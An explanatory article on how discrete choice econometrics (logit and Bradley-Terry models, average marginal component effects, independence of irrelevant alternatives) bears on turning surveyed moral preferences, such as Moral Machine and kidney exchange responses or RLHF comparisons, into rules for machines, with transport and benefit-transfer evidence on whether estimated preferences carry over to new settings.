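# What discrete choice econometrics teaches about generalizing elicited moral preferences

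## How are people's moral choices collected and turned into rules for machines?

Discrete choice econometrics is a branch of economics used to infer what people value from the options they pick. Its practitioners estimate how much weight people give to each feature of an option, then use those weights to forecast choices that nobody has observed yet. Koyejo recounts an early example in *Human Preference Models*. The economist Daniel McFadden used such a model to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway around San Francisco before the railway existed, and he later received a Nobel prize for the theory behind the model.

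Over the past decade computer scientists have applied the same models to moral questions, such as whom a self-driving car should spare or which patient should get a kidney. Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Models of moral decision making*, observe that their field built its models for consumers seeking the best purchase within a budget, and long neglected people trying to do what is right. They nevertheless call moral choice models "an obvious candidate to equip artificial agents with a human-inspired moral compass". But any survey covers a limited set of cases, and a machine that acts on the results will encounter others. Choice modellers have studied for decades whether estimated preferences still hold in new cases.

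### Choices between described options

A stated-choice experiment is a survey in which people choose between described options whose features the researcher varies systematically. It is also called a discrete choice experiment or choice-based conjoint. Each feature is called an attribute, and each value it can take is called a level. In a survey about transplants, for example, the patient's age might be an attribute with the levels 30 and 70. The options in one question form the choice set.

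Varying several attributes independently lets the researcher separate influences that tend to be correlated. Older patients are often sicker, so hospital records alone may not show whether doctors who favour the young are really favouring the healthy. A survey can include as many healthy 70-year-olds and sick 30-year-olds as the researcher needs. Koyejo says, however, that real choices can be more accurate evidence, because people may not respond well to hypothetical situations, but that records of real choices may not cover the cases of interest.

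### From choices to weights

The usual analysis starts from a random utility model, in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of a measured value and a random term. Write $x_{i1}, x_{i2}, \dots$ for the attributes of option $i$ and $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ for the weights people give them. Then

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad V_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots$$

The random term $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything the researcher did not record, such as a careless click or a consideration missing from the description. A person choosing between options A and B picks A when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $V_A - V_B$.

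Turning this into a probability takes an assumption about the random terms. The logit model assumes that they are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such terms follows the logistic distribution, which has a simple formula, and so

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu (V_A - V_B)}} = \frac{e^{\mu V_A}}{e^{\mu V_A}+e^{\mu V_B}}.$$

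The scale $\mu$ is how strongly measured value drives choices relative to noise. It cannot be separated from the size of the weights using a single dataset, because doubling $\mu$ and halving every $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore usually set $\mu$ to 1. If one group's weights then come out half as large as another's, the group may have the same priorities but answer less consistently.

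To get from two options to many, Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, treats the choice as a contest between option $i$ and the best of its rivals. The maximum of several independent extreme value terms with a common scale is again an extreme value term, so the contest is another two-option logit. Working it through gives, for a choice set $C$,

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{\mu V_j}}.$$

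Under this formula, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). With $\mu = 1$ and $p_i = e^{V_i}$, the two-option case becomes $P(A) = p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. This is the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from match results.

Some numbers from a real survey make this concrete. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The reference patient is 30, had one alcoholic drink a month before diagnosis and has no other major health problem. Relative to that patient, their estimates imply a weight of −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for five drinks a day and −1.23 for skin cancer in remission. (These are natural logarithms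 of the paper's attribute-based scores, matched to patients by profile number; the printed table seems to set some scores beside the wrong patients.)

Patient A is 30, drinks heavily and is in remission from skin cancer, so $V_A = -2.03 - 1.23 = -3.26$. Patient B is 70, drinks rarely and is otherwise healthy, so $V_B = -2.42$. The difference is −0.84, and the probability that a respondent picks A is $1/(1+e^{0.84})$, or about 0.30. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version that estimated a separate score for each patient instead of adding up weights, and in that version the probability is about 0.34.

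A third patient, C, is 30, drinks heavily and is otherwise healthy ($V_C = -2.03$). With C included, the formula for several options gives A 15 per cent, B 34 per cent and C 51 per cent, and the odds between A and B stay at about three to seven. No respondent chose among three patients, so these figures come from the formula alone.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral choices of this kind comes from a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, somebody dies either way, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) drew the potential victims from twenty characters, including a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat, with up to five on each side. They had little hope of learning people's preferences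 from accident records, because drivers who die cannot report whether they faced a dilemma and those who survive may not have noticed one.

The accidents vary nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- the young or the elderly
- women or men
- the fit or the less fit
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians or passengers
- people crossing legally or jaywalkers
- staying on course or swerving

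Each session has 13 accidents. Two focus on each of the first six factors, and the other is completely random. The last three factors vary alongside the others. This design can generate about 26 million distinct scenarios, not counting the completely random ones. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

Awad and colleagues did not fit a logit model to these data. They reported average marginal component effects (AMCEs), a measure due to Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. The AMCE is the average change in the chance that an option is chosen when one attribute changes level, averaged over the other attributes. Hainmueller and colleagues explain it with an election. Take a rich candidate and a particular opponent, and find the probability that voters choose the rich candidate. Find the same probability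 for a poor but otherwise identical candidate against the same opponent, and subtract. Repeat this for every other combination of candidate and opponent, and average the differences, giving each combination its share in the design. In symbols,

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{z} \big[\Pr(\text{chosen} \mid t_1, z) - \Pr(\text{chosen} \mid t_0, z)\big]\, p(z),$$

where $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the two levels being compared, $z$ is one combination of everything else in the choice, and $p(z)$ is the frequency of that combination. Because the survey assigns levels at random, a simple regression can estimate the quantity. It needs no theory of how respondents decide: they may be weighing everything or following a rule of thumb.

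The strongest preferences in the Moral Machine were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. For age, Awad and colleagues report an AMCE of 0.49. Because the age accidents always set younger characters against older ones, this means respondents spared the younger side about three times in four. The preference for letting the car stay on course was slight, at 0.06. Preferences also varied by region. Awad and colleagues statistically grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The sample was self-selected, but the regional differences correlated with independent measures of culture and institutions.

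An AMCE depends partly on $p(z)$, which the researcher picks, so it isn't a fixed fact about people's values. Most Moral Machine accidents set unlike groups against each other, such as men against women. Awad and colleagues expected that if accidents with similar groups on both sides were equally common, the effects of five of the character factors would halve and those of law, intervention and being a passenger would rise. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai show how much this choice can matter by reanalysing a survey on American politicians in which a candidate's gender had almost no average effect in congressional races. After they reweighted the imaginary candidates to resemble actual members of Congress, women were at a disadvantage as Republicans and at an advantage as Democrats.

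Nor does a table of AMCEs tell a car what to do in a particular accident. For that, someone has to fit a model that scores whole outcomes. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did so with 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pairwise choices from many people.
2. Estimate a vector of weights for each person, using a random utility model with normally distributed noise in place of the logit's extreme value noise.
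3. Condense the individual models into a single set of weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, apply a voting rule to the choices that the condensed model predicts.

They also proved that, under their model, the option with the highest measured value is an acceptable winner under every common voting rule, so in the last step the machine can multiply each option's attributes by their weights and choose the largest total. The noise in the respondents' choices does not affect this step, so a 51 to 49 split produces the same action as a 95 to 5 split.

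Researchers still use the dataset this way. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model with 24 weights to each of 137 countries' responses and treats each country as a voter. It then computes each country's vote on 10,000 dilemmas with randomly generated attribute values, so the votes are predictions about cases the country's residents never judged.

None of this settles whether a government should adopt the answers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features, which conflicts with the public's preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues did not urge policymakers to follow that preference, but they did tell them to expect a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children.

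### The kidney exchange study

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange swaps donors between such pairs, and in several countries an algorithm chooses the matches. Often more than one set of matches yields the maximum number of transplants, so the algorithm needs a rule for breaking ties. As a proof of concept, Freedman and colleagues set out to derive this rule from ordinary people's moral judgments.

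To choose the attributes, the researchers first asked a hundred workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to each name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age led with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health unrelated to kidney disease had 44 in favour and 9 against. The next category, having dependents, had only 18 mentions in favour, and the researchers dropped it and everything below it. The count for age is probably inflated, since the instructions used age as their example.

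Next they gave each of the three attributes the two levels used in the worked example above, which makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model turned these comparisons into one score per patient.

| Patient | Score from the survey | Substitute weight in the same order |
|---|---|---|
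| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

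The modified algorithm finds the solutions that allow the most transplants, then picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues compared it with the ordinary algorithm, which breaks ties arbitrarily, in 20 runs over five simulated years. Both matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall. The ordinary algorithm matched every type of patient at about that rate, whereas the modified one matched patients at the top of the table nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, chiefly those with a type O patient.

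Under the Bradley-Terry formula, respondents pick a patient with a score of 1.000 over one with a score of 0.236 about four times in five, but this doesn't mean that saving the first is four times as important. The kidney study treats choice probabilities as measures of benefit to society, which Noothigattu and colleagues consider its main limitation. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry, so they ran a further test, shown in the third column of the table, in which they replaced the scores with almost equal weights in the same order. The matches hardly changed. Only the ranking had mattered, which is reassuring for a rule used just to break ties. The result would not be reassuring if the exchange had to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another. The researchers declined to use the scores for such choices because they had not asked respondents about numbers of patients.

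A single ranking also hides disagreement. The algorithm will always favour a light drinker over a heavy drinker when both are 30, though some respondents chose the other way. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), estimated a distribution of weights across people and had the algorithm draw new weights from it for each new pair.

### Learning from human feedback

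The third route from choices to machine behaviour is used far more widely than the first two. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard sequence, in which developers first use many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then use its scores as a stand-in for human judgment while they train the language model itself.

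The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula again. With $R(a)$ for the reward of answer $a$,

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{e^{R(a)} + e^{R(b)}}.$$

For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by $-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$ and adjusts it to make the total penalty small. If the preferred answer scores two points above the rejected one, the formula gives that preference a probability of 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the penalty is 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, a description that also fits estimating a two-option logit. Koyejo equates reward in reinforcement learning with utility in choice modelling.

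A reward model that uses the logit formula also has the logit model's limits. Adding ten points to every answer's reward does not change the probability of any choice, so the comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and a score of seven means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

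Freedman and colleagues chose the three attributes that respondents saw in the kidney study. In RLHF, a chatbot's answer comes with no list of attributes, so the reward model has to learn from the text what made people prefer it. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, briefly describes the second stage, in which an optimisation method adjusts the language model to earn as much reward as possible. This pushes the model towards whatever answers score highest, including kinds of answer that nobody compared.

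### How a new decision can differ from the survey

Transfer means using preferences estimated from one set of choices to predict or make choices in a different setting. All three routes depend on it. An AI system's decision can differ from the questions that people answered in at least these ways:

- There are new options. Respondents compared two patients or two outcomes at a time, while a car may have several possible paths and an exchange many possible sets of matches.
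- The options have new attributes or new levels. Nobody in the kidney survey judged a patient of 50, or one with small children. Freedman and colleagues note that a real exchange would need more than two ages.
- The stakes are real. No one lost a kidney or a life because of a respondent's click, and the respondent gave up nothing by clicking.
- Someone else decides. The kidney respondents imagined allocating the organ themselves, and visitors to the Moral Machine judged what a car should do. In use, a company or a hospital applies one rule to every case, through a machine.
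- The outcomes are risks instead of certainties. The Moral Machine showed only certain deaths, though Awad and colleagues point out that harm on the road is more often merely possible, and that cars will have to divide the risk among the people around them.

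## When have preferences measured in one setting predicted choices in another?

Transport researchers can directly test whether preference weights transfer. They estimate the weights from journeys people make in one city or year, use them to predict journeys in another, and compare the predictions with actual counts. Their best-known forecast, for the BART railway, came very close to the total number of riders, but only after they corrected it once the trains were running.

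### The BART forecast

In 1970 planners mostly forecast travel with gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls that these models were little help with questions such as how a new railway would affect travel. He proposed modelling individual travellers instead, at a time when the BART railway was under construction. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and reinterviewed them in 1975, after BART had opened.

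*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train 1977) describes one of the models and how it performed. Train fitted a logit model to the real journeys to work of 771 people, who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. The model had weights for cost, time in the vehicle, walking time, waiting time and several facts about the household. It also had constants, which are fixed amounts added to each option's measured value to represent everything about the option that the researcher did not measure, such as comfort or the fear of crime.

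To forecast BART's share, Train had to describe the railway in the same terms as the existing options. He could calculate its travel times, but he couldn't estimate a constant for it because nobody in the first sample had ridden it. He therefore used the walk-to-bus constant for walking to BART and the drive-to-bus constant for driving to BART. He then used the logit formula to calculate the probability that each commuter in the 1975 sample would use each option, and averaged these probabilities across commuters to predict the shares.

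McFadden reports that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15 per cent of work trips. His team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. He says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. Train's results show the size of the first error.

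| Journey to work | Actual, all options (%) | Predicted, all options (%) | Actual, without walking to BART (%) | Predicted, without walking to BART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 59.5 | 53.2 | 59.9 | 55.8 |
| Sharing a car | 21.6 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 22.9 |
| Bus | 12.1 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| BART, reached on foot | 0.6 | 7.5 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 6.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

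With every option included, the model predicted a BART share of 12.3 per cent, which is closer to the official forecast than to the actual 6.8 per cent. The last two columns show Train's results after he removed the option of walking to BART and the four people who had chosen it. McFadden's published figures match these columns for every way of travelling, so the famous 6.3 per cent seems to have been calculated after the railway opened. The sample was also small. If four people were 0.63 per cent of it, it had about 635 commuters, of whom about 39 reached BART by bus or car, and the margin of error on their share is about two percentage points either way.

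Train looked for the causes of the error. Two models that did not assume IIA still overpredicted the use of public transport, by 35 and 22 per cent compared with the logit model's 37, so he doubted that IIA was the main cause. He then fitted the original model to the 1975 data. The constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the bus constant he had originally used for it, so something the model left out was putting people off walking to BART. Train had wondered whether the car parks around many stations made the walk unpleasant, but he found no significant difference between the weights on walking time to BART and to buses. He attributed much of the remaining error to bad data. Average walking times to the bus were 1.78 times as long in the first sample as in the second, although the bus network had hardly changed, so the times in the second sample were probably too short. He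 called these conclusions tentative.

The largest error thus came from an unmeasured quality of the new option. An AI system that uses old moral weights to score a new kind of option also needs a constant for that option. Omitting the constant amounts to assuming that nothing outside the listed attributes matters.

BART was also an easier case than a moral survey in one respect, because its model was based on trips people had actually made. McFadden thinks questions about hypothetical choices have since improved forecasts for unfamiliar products by showing how people perceive those products.

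### Moving travel models between cities and years

Many cities have too little data to estimate their own travel model, so they borrow one. The literature review in the National Academies' *Travel Demand Forecasting* (2012) calls the evidence on this practice mixed. Two early studies reached opposite conclusions from similar models. Atherton and Ben-Akiva concluded in 1976 that a model of commuting in Washington could be used in two other areas. Talvitie and Kirshner (1978), in *Specification, Transferability and the Effect of Data Outliers*, used the same variables with data from Washington, Minneapolis-St Paul and San Francisco, and found that the weights "do not appear transferable within region, between regions, or in time". They suspected that this was partly because the datasets had been prepared differently.

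The answer also depends on the test. A strict one checks whether the weights in the two places are statistically equal, and borrowed models often fail it. Koppelman and Wilmot proposed a more forgiving measure, the transfer index, which Fox and Hess (2010), in *Review of evidence for temporal transferability of mode-destination models*, define as

$$TI = \frac{LL_{\text{borrowed}} - LL_{\text{reference}}}{LL_{\text{local}} - LL_{\text{reference}}}.$$

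Here $LL$ is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to the choices people made in the new place. The local model uses weights estimated there. The crude reference model typically assigns everybody the same probabilities, equal to the overall share of people who chose each option. An index of 1 means the borrowed model predicts as well as the local one, and an index of 0 means it predicts no better than the reference model.

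By this measure the record is fairly good. Koppelman and Wilmot compared three sectors of the Washington area and rejected the hypothesis that the weights were equal across them, yet the borrowed models supplied close to 80 per cent of the information that the local ones did. For travel between Canadian cities, the figure ranged from 50 to 93 per cent. Badoe and Miller used a model estimated on Toronto commuters in 1964 to predict how people there travelled to work in 1986. They also rejected equal weights, but one version of the model had an index of 0.89.

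Measured preferences predict choices better when the two settings are similar. In a comparison of ten Canadian cities, Winnipeg's weights did not differ significantly from those of Edmonton or Calgary, which were similar in size, population and transport, but did differ from those of Toronto and Ottawa. Adding detail has helped less reliably. Facts about travellers usually improved predictions, but the most finely divided Toronto models transferred worse even though they fitted the data better. Fox and Hess suspect overfitting, meaning that the extra weights reflected chance features of the 1964 sample.

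The simplest way to correct the model is to adjust only its constants until it reproduces the overall share of people choosing each option in the new city. The National Academies report that this improves predictions substantially, but it requires knowing those shares. A city can count its bus passengers, but the designers of a self-driving car would have to run another survey to estimate what people would choose in the accidents it will face.

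There is less evidence about longer periods. Fox and Hess found six studies that compared the weights in models of how people travel at two dates, and four of them supported transfer. Nearly all the evidence was about commuting and most of it covered less than ten years, whereas planners forecast up to thirty years ahead. Fox, Daly and colleagues (2014) later tested models of Toronto commuters over longer gaps. According to a summary by the consultancy RSG, transfer generally got worse as the gap grew. Another Toronto study found that the weight on a minute of travel to work shrank from −0.13 in 1964 to −0.08 in 1996. Fox and Hess expect commuting to be easier to predict than other travel because people do it regularly, whereas people almost never have to choose whom a car should hit.

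### Moving values between sites

Environmental economists similarly use benefit transfer, which Boyle, Parmeter and colleagues define as applying a money value estimated at one place, the study site, to another, the policy site. For example, an agency might use what households near one lake would pay for cleaner water to judge a clean-up at a second lake. To test the method, researchers also run an original study at the second lake and calculate the percentage difference between the two values.

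Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, collected 1,071 such gaps from 31 studies. The median error was 39 per cent. In a presentation of the work, Kaul and colleagues reported a mean of 172 per cent and a maximum of 7,496 per cent. Without outliers, the median was 33 per cent and the mean was 42 per cent. So a typical transfer is off by a third or more, and a few are too inaccurate to use.

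Adjusting for known differences between places does not always make transferred values more accurate. Kaul and colleagues found that transferring a function, which lets the value vary with the characteristics of the site and its people, was usually more accurate than transferring a single number. However, *Benefit transfer in Europe* (2004), a study of what people would pay to avoid episodes of ill health, found an average error of 38 per cent between countries. Adjusting for income, health and other measured differences did not reduce it. Some of the error in all these tests may come from the original studies, because the benchmark is itself an estimate. Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, list measurement as one of three sources of error.

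Even the choice of units can change what a measured preference predicts in a new setting. Johnston and Zawojska, in *Relative Versus Absolute Commodity Measurements in Benefit Transfer*, give the example of a policy that affects 20 acres of a 200-acre marsh. An analyst can record this as 20 acres or as 10 per cent, and the choice often makes no difference within that marsh, but the two measures give different predictions for a marsh of another size. The same problem arises with lives saved. If every accident in a survey puts five people at risk, a weight per life saved fits the answers exactly as well as a weight per fifth of the people saved. In an accident with fifty people at risk, saving ten is worth ten times as much under the per-life weight as under the per-fifth weight.

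In health care, this work is at an early stage. ISPOR's *Landmark Analysis in Value in Health Uncovers Potential Research Efficiency Gains* (2025) announced a review that maps existing studies of patients' preferences, as groundwork for transferring those preferences to other settings. It names type 2 diabetes, psoriasis, cancer and multiple sclerosis as the most promising areas.

Nobody has measured comparable error rates for moral weights. But errors of this size would matter in the kidney study, where the weights were −2.42 for being 70 and −2.03 for drinking heavily. If the weight on drinking were 39 per cent larger in another population, it would be −2.82, and a 70-year-old light drinker would move ahead of a 30-year-old heavy drinker.

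### The scale problem

Some predictions from one setting to another fail even though people's priorities are the same in both. Researchers can estimate only the product of weight and scale from choices, and scale is lower where choices are noisier. Suppose that 73 per cent of respondents choose to save the larger of two groups. In a logit model, this means that scale times the difference in value is about 1, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. If people in another setting have the same weights but twice the scale, perhaps because they think harder or because the descriptions leave less out, the product is 2 and 88 per cent save the larger group. With half the scale, 62 per cent would.

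Ratios of weights avoid this problem, because the scale cancels:

$$\frac{\mu\beta_1}{\mu\beta_2} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}.$$

In Train's model, the weight on a minute of walking was 2.43 times the weight on a minute's wages, so commuters valued walking time at 243 per cent of their pay. Doubling the noise would have halved both weights without changing their ratio. The ratio can still change if people's priorities change. The money values in benefit transfer are typically ratios of this kind, with the weight on cost as the denominator, so a difference in scale alone cannot explain their 39 per cent error.

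Scale does not affect the choices of Noothigattu and colleagues' procedure, which always picks the option with the highest measured value. But it can change the result when an algorithm adds up scores derived from choice probabilities, as the kidney exchange algorithm does to break ties. For example, two solutions might each allow two transplants. The first saves a 30-year-old light drinker in remission from cancer (score 0.236) and a 70-year-old heavy drinker in remission (0.003). The second saves two 30-year-old heavy drinkers who are otherwise healthy (0.103 each). The first wins by 0.239 to 0.206. If the respondents had held the same priorities but answered with half the scale, every score would be the square root of its current value, and the second solution would win by 0.642 to 0.541. Such reversals were probably rare in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, because replacing the scores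 with nearly equal ones hardly changed the matches.

Researchers who have both survey answers and real choices can estimate the difference in scale. They set the scale of the survey to 1, give the real choices an unknown scale $\mu$, and require both to share the same weights:

$$V^{\text{survey}} = \beta x, \qquad V^{\text{real}} = \mu\,\beta x.$$

They then find the values of $\beta$ and $\mu$ that make the two sets of choices together most probable. This works because a pure difference in scale multiplies every weight by the same number. If separate models give weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 in the survey and 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4 in real choices, the relative scale is 2 and the priorities agree. If the third weight in real choices were 1.5, no single multiplier would fit all three. *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Swait and Louviere,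 1993) introduced a formal test that compares the joint model's fit with that of two separate models. Analysts usually let each dataset keep its own constants, because surveys predict an option's overall popularity poorly.

Joint estimation also works across two cities. The National Academies review describes a Finnish study in which it was generally the best way to transfer a model from Helsinki to Turku. It always needs some choices from the new setting, however, and there are no real choices to add for the accidents in the Moral Machine.

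### Average effects and the mix of cases

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on the mix of cases in the survey, as de la Cuesta and colleagues showed for candidates' gender in a reanalysis. In a moral survey, a different mix can reverse the apparent preference.

In a hypothetical survey, 100 respondents judge a series of accidents, each with one young and one old pedestrian. Forty respondents always save the young person. The other sixty save whoever is crossing legally, and if both or neither are, they save the old person. If both pedestrians always have the same signal, the young person is saved 40 per cent of the time and the AMCE of being young is −0.20. If the signals instead differ in half of the accidents, and the young person crosses legally in half of those, the sixty save the young person a quarter of the time. The young person is then saved 55 per cent of the time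 overall and the AMCE becomes +0.10, even though every respondent's preferences are the same as before.

The Moral Machine generated accidents at random under rules that its designers wrote. For example, it never offered a choice between two groups of passengers, because that would have required a second car. Accidents without crossing signals came up more often than accidents with them, and Awad and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this, saying that the original frequencies "do not reflect distributions in reality, and thus are not defensible". But they weighted the different legal situations equally, which doesn't match real roads either. De la Cuesta and colleagues could look up what real candidates are like, but nobody has a comparable record of accidents in which a car can spare one group only by killing another. The published effects therefore describe the website's accidents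 and may not hold for others.

### Average effects and majorities

In the second version of the example, the AMCE favours the young, although sixty of the hundred respondents would save the old person, all else being equal. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that this can happen even when every respondent is perfectly consistent. An AMCE combines how many people lean each way with how often the attribute decides their choice, so a minority that cares intensely can outweigh a majority that cares a little. Abramson and colleagues objected to the common reading of a positive AMCE as a majority preference, and showed how to calculate limits on the share of people who favour a feature.

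Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023) that the AMCE measures how a feature changes a candidate's expected vote share, which is what election researchers usually want to know. That figure should reflect how strongly voters feel, because a voter who mildly prefers men but cares mainly about taxes will often vote for a woman. Ganter's *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2023) concluded that the AMCE is suited to studying effects on choices but not to describing preferences. To describe preferences, Ganter proposed a different average, based on direct comparisons between options that differ in the attribute.

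Both sides are right about the mathematics, so which quantity officials need depends on how they will use it. If they want to know how many people would agree with what cars do over a year of accidents, an average over a realistic mix of accidents is appropriate, and strength of feeling should count. If they are deciding whether to let cars consider age at all, they may want to know what most people think about age, which an AMCE does not measure.

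In the Moral Machine, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age was 0.49, one of its largest. No respondent's effect can exceed 1, so at least 49 per cent of respondents favoured the young, if each counts equally, and the true share is very likely a majority. The AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course is much less informative about how many people favoured it. It could arise if 53 per cent of people always stayed on course and 47 per cent always swerved, or if 20 per cent always stayed on course and the other 80 per cent leaned slightly towards swerving, with an average effect of −0.175.

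## What happens when a new option joins the choice?

Most surveys of moral choice show two options at a time. A logit model estimated from the answers can also forecast choices from a larger set, but the forecast relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. Experiments on consumer choice have often contradicted IIA, and more recently some experiments on moral choice have too.

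### Where the assumption comes from

IIA follows from the logit formula in one step. Set the scale to 1 and divide the probability of choosing option $i$ from a choice set $C$ by the probability of choosing option $j$:

$$\frac{P(i \mid C)}{P(j \mid C)} = \frac{e^{V_i} / \sum_{k \in C} e^{V_k}}{e^{V_j} / \sum_{k \in C} e^{V_k}} = e^{V_i - V_j}.$$

The other options appear only in the denominator, which is the same for both probabilities and cancels when one is divided by the other. A new option makes the denominator larger, which reduces every existing option's probability by the same proportion. In the worked example from the kidney study, adding a third patient roughly halved the first two patients' chances, from 30 and 70 per cent to 15 and 34 per cent.

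Conversely, the psychologist Duncan Luce proved that if IIA holds, choices follow the logit model, in which every option has a fixed score and people choose it with a probability equal to its score divided by the total score of the available options. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) points out that no other model of choice satisfies IIA, so evidence against IIA is evidence against the logit model.

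The logit model's weak point is its assumption that the random terms are independent. Similar options usually share features that the researcher did not record. Someone who likes one of them for an unrecorded reason will probably like the other for the same reason, so their random terms are correlated.

### Near-duplicates

In the textbook example, half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route and timetable, identical except for its colour. All three options have the same measured value, so the logit model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, and the share who drive will fall from 50 to 33 per cent. But one would expect about half to keep driving and the other half to split between the two buses.

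The same thing can happen with a moral choice. Suppose that after an earthquake, one rescue team can go to either a collapsed school (plan A) or a collapsed hospital (plan B), and 60 per cent of people prefer A. Planning software then adds plan A′, which sends the same team to the same school by a slightly different road. In the logit model, odds of 60 to 40 mean that $e^{V_A} = 1.5$ when $e^{V_B} = 1$, and A′ has the same value as A. The forecast for A is therefore $1.5 / (1.5 + 1.5 + 1)$, or 37.5 per cent.

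| | Plan A (%) | Plan A′ (%) | Plan B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between A and B | 60 | – | 40 |
| Logit forecast with A′ added | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| People who regard A and A′ as the same | 30 | 30 | 40 |

In the last row the odds between A and B have moved from three to two to three to four, which IIA rules out.

How much harm this does depends on how a system uses the model. A machine that picks the option with the highest measured value, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' procedure, will send the team to the school with or without the duplicate. The duplicate matters if the system reports how much public support each course of action has, or chooses at random in proportion to the forecast shares. One duplicate raises the forecast support for going to the school from 60 to 75 per cent. With ten versions of the plan on the list, which software can easily produce, the figure is 94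 per cent, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Asking people to vote on the full list does not fully solve the problem. In the last row of the table, plan B gets the most votes, even though 60 per cent of voters would rather send the team to the school.

### Models that relax the assumption

A nested logit model deals with near-duplicates by grouping them. The analyst puts similar options into a nest and allows their random terms to be correlated. If the two school plans form one nest and the hospital plan stands alone, the probability that a person chooses either school plan is

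$$P(\text{school}) = \frac{\left(e^{V_A/\lambda} + e^{V_{A'}/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}}{\left(e^{V_A/\lambda} + e^{V_{A'}/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda} + e^{V_B}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the options in the nest have more in common. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary logit and gives the school 75 per cent. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it gives 68 per cent, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it gives 60 per cent, the school's share without the duplicate. Within the nest, an ordinary logit divides the choices between A and A′, so IIA still holds there.

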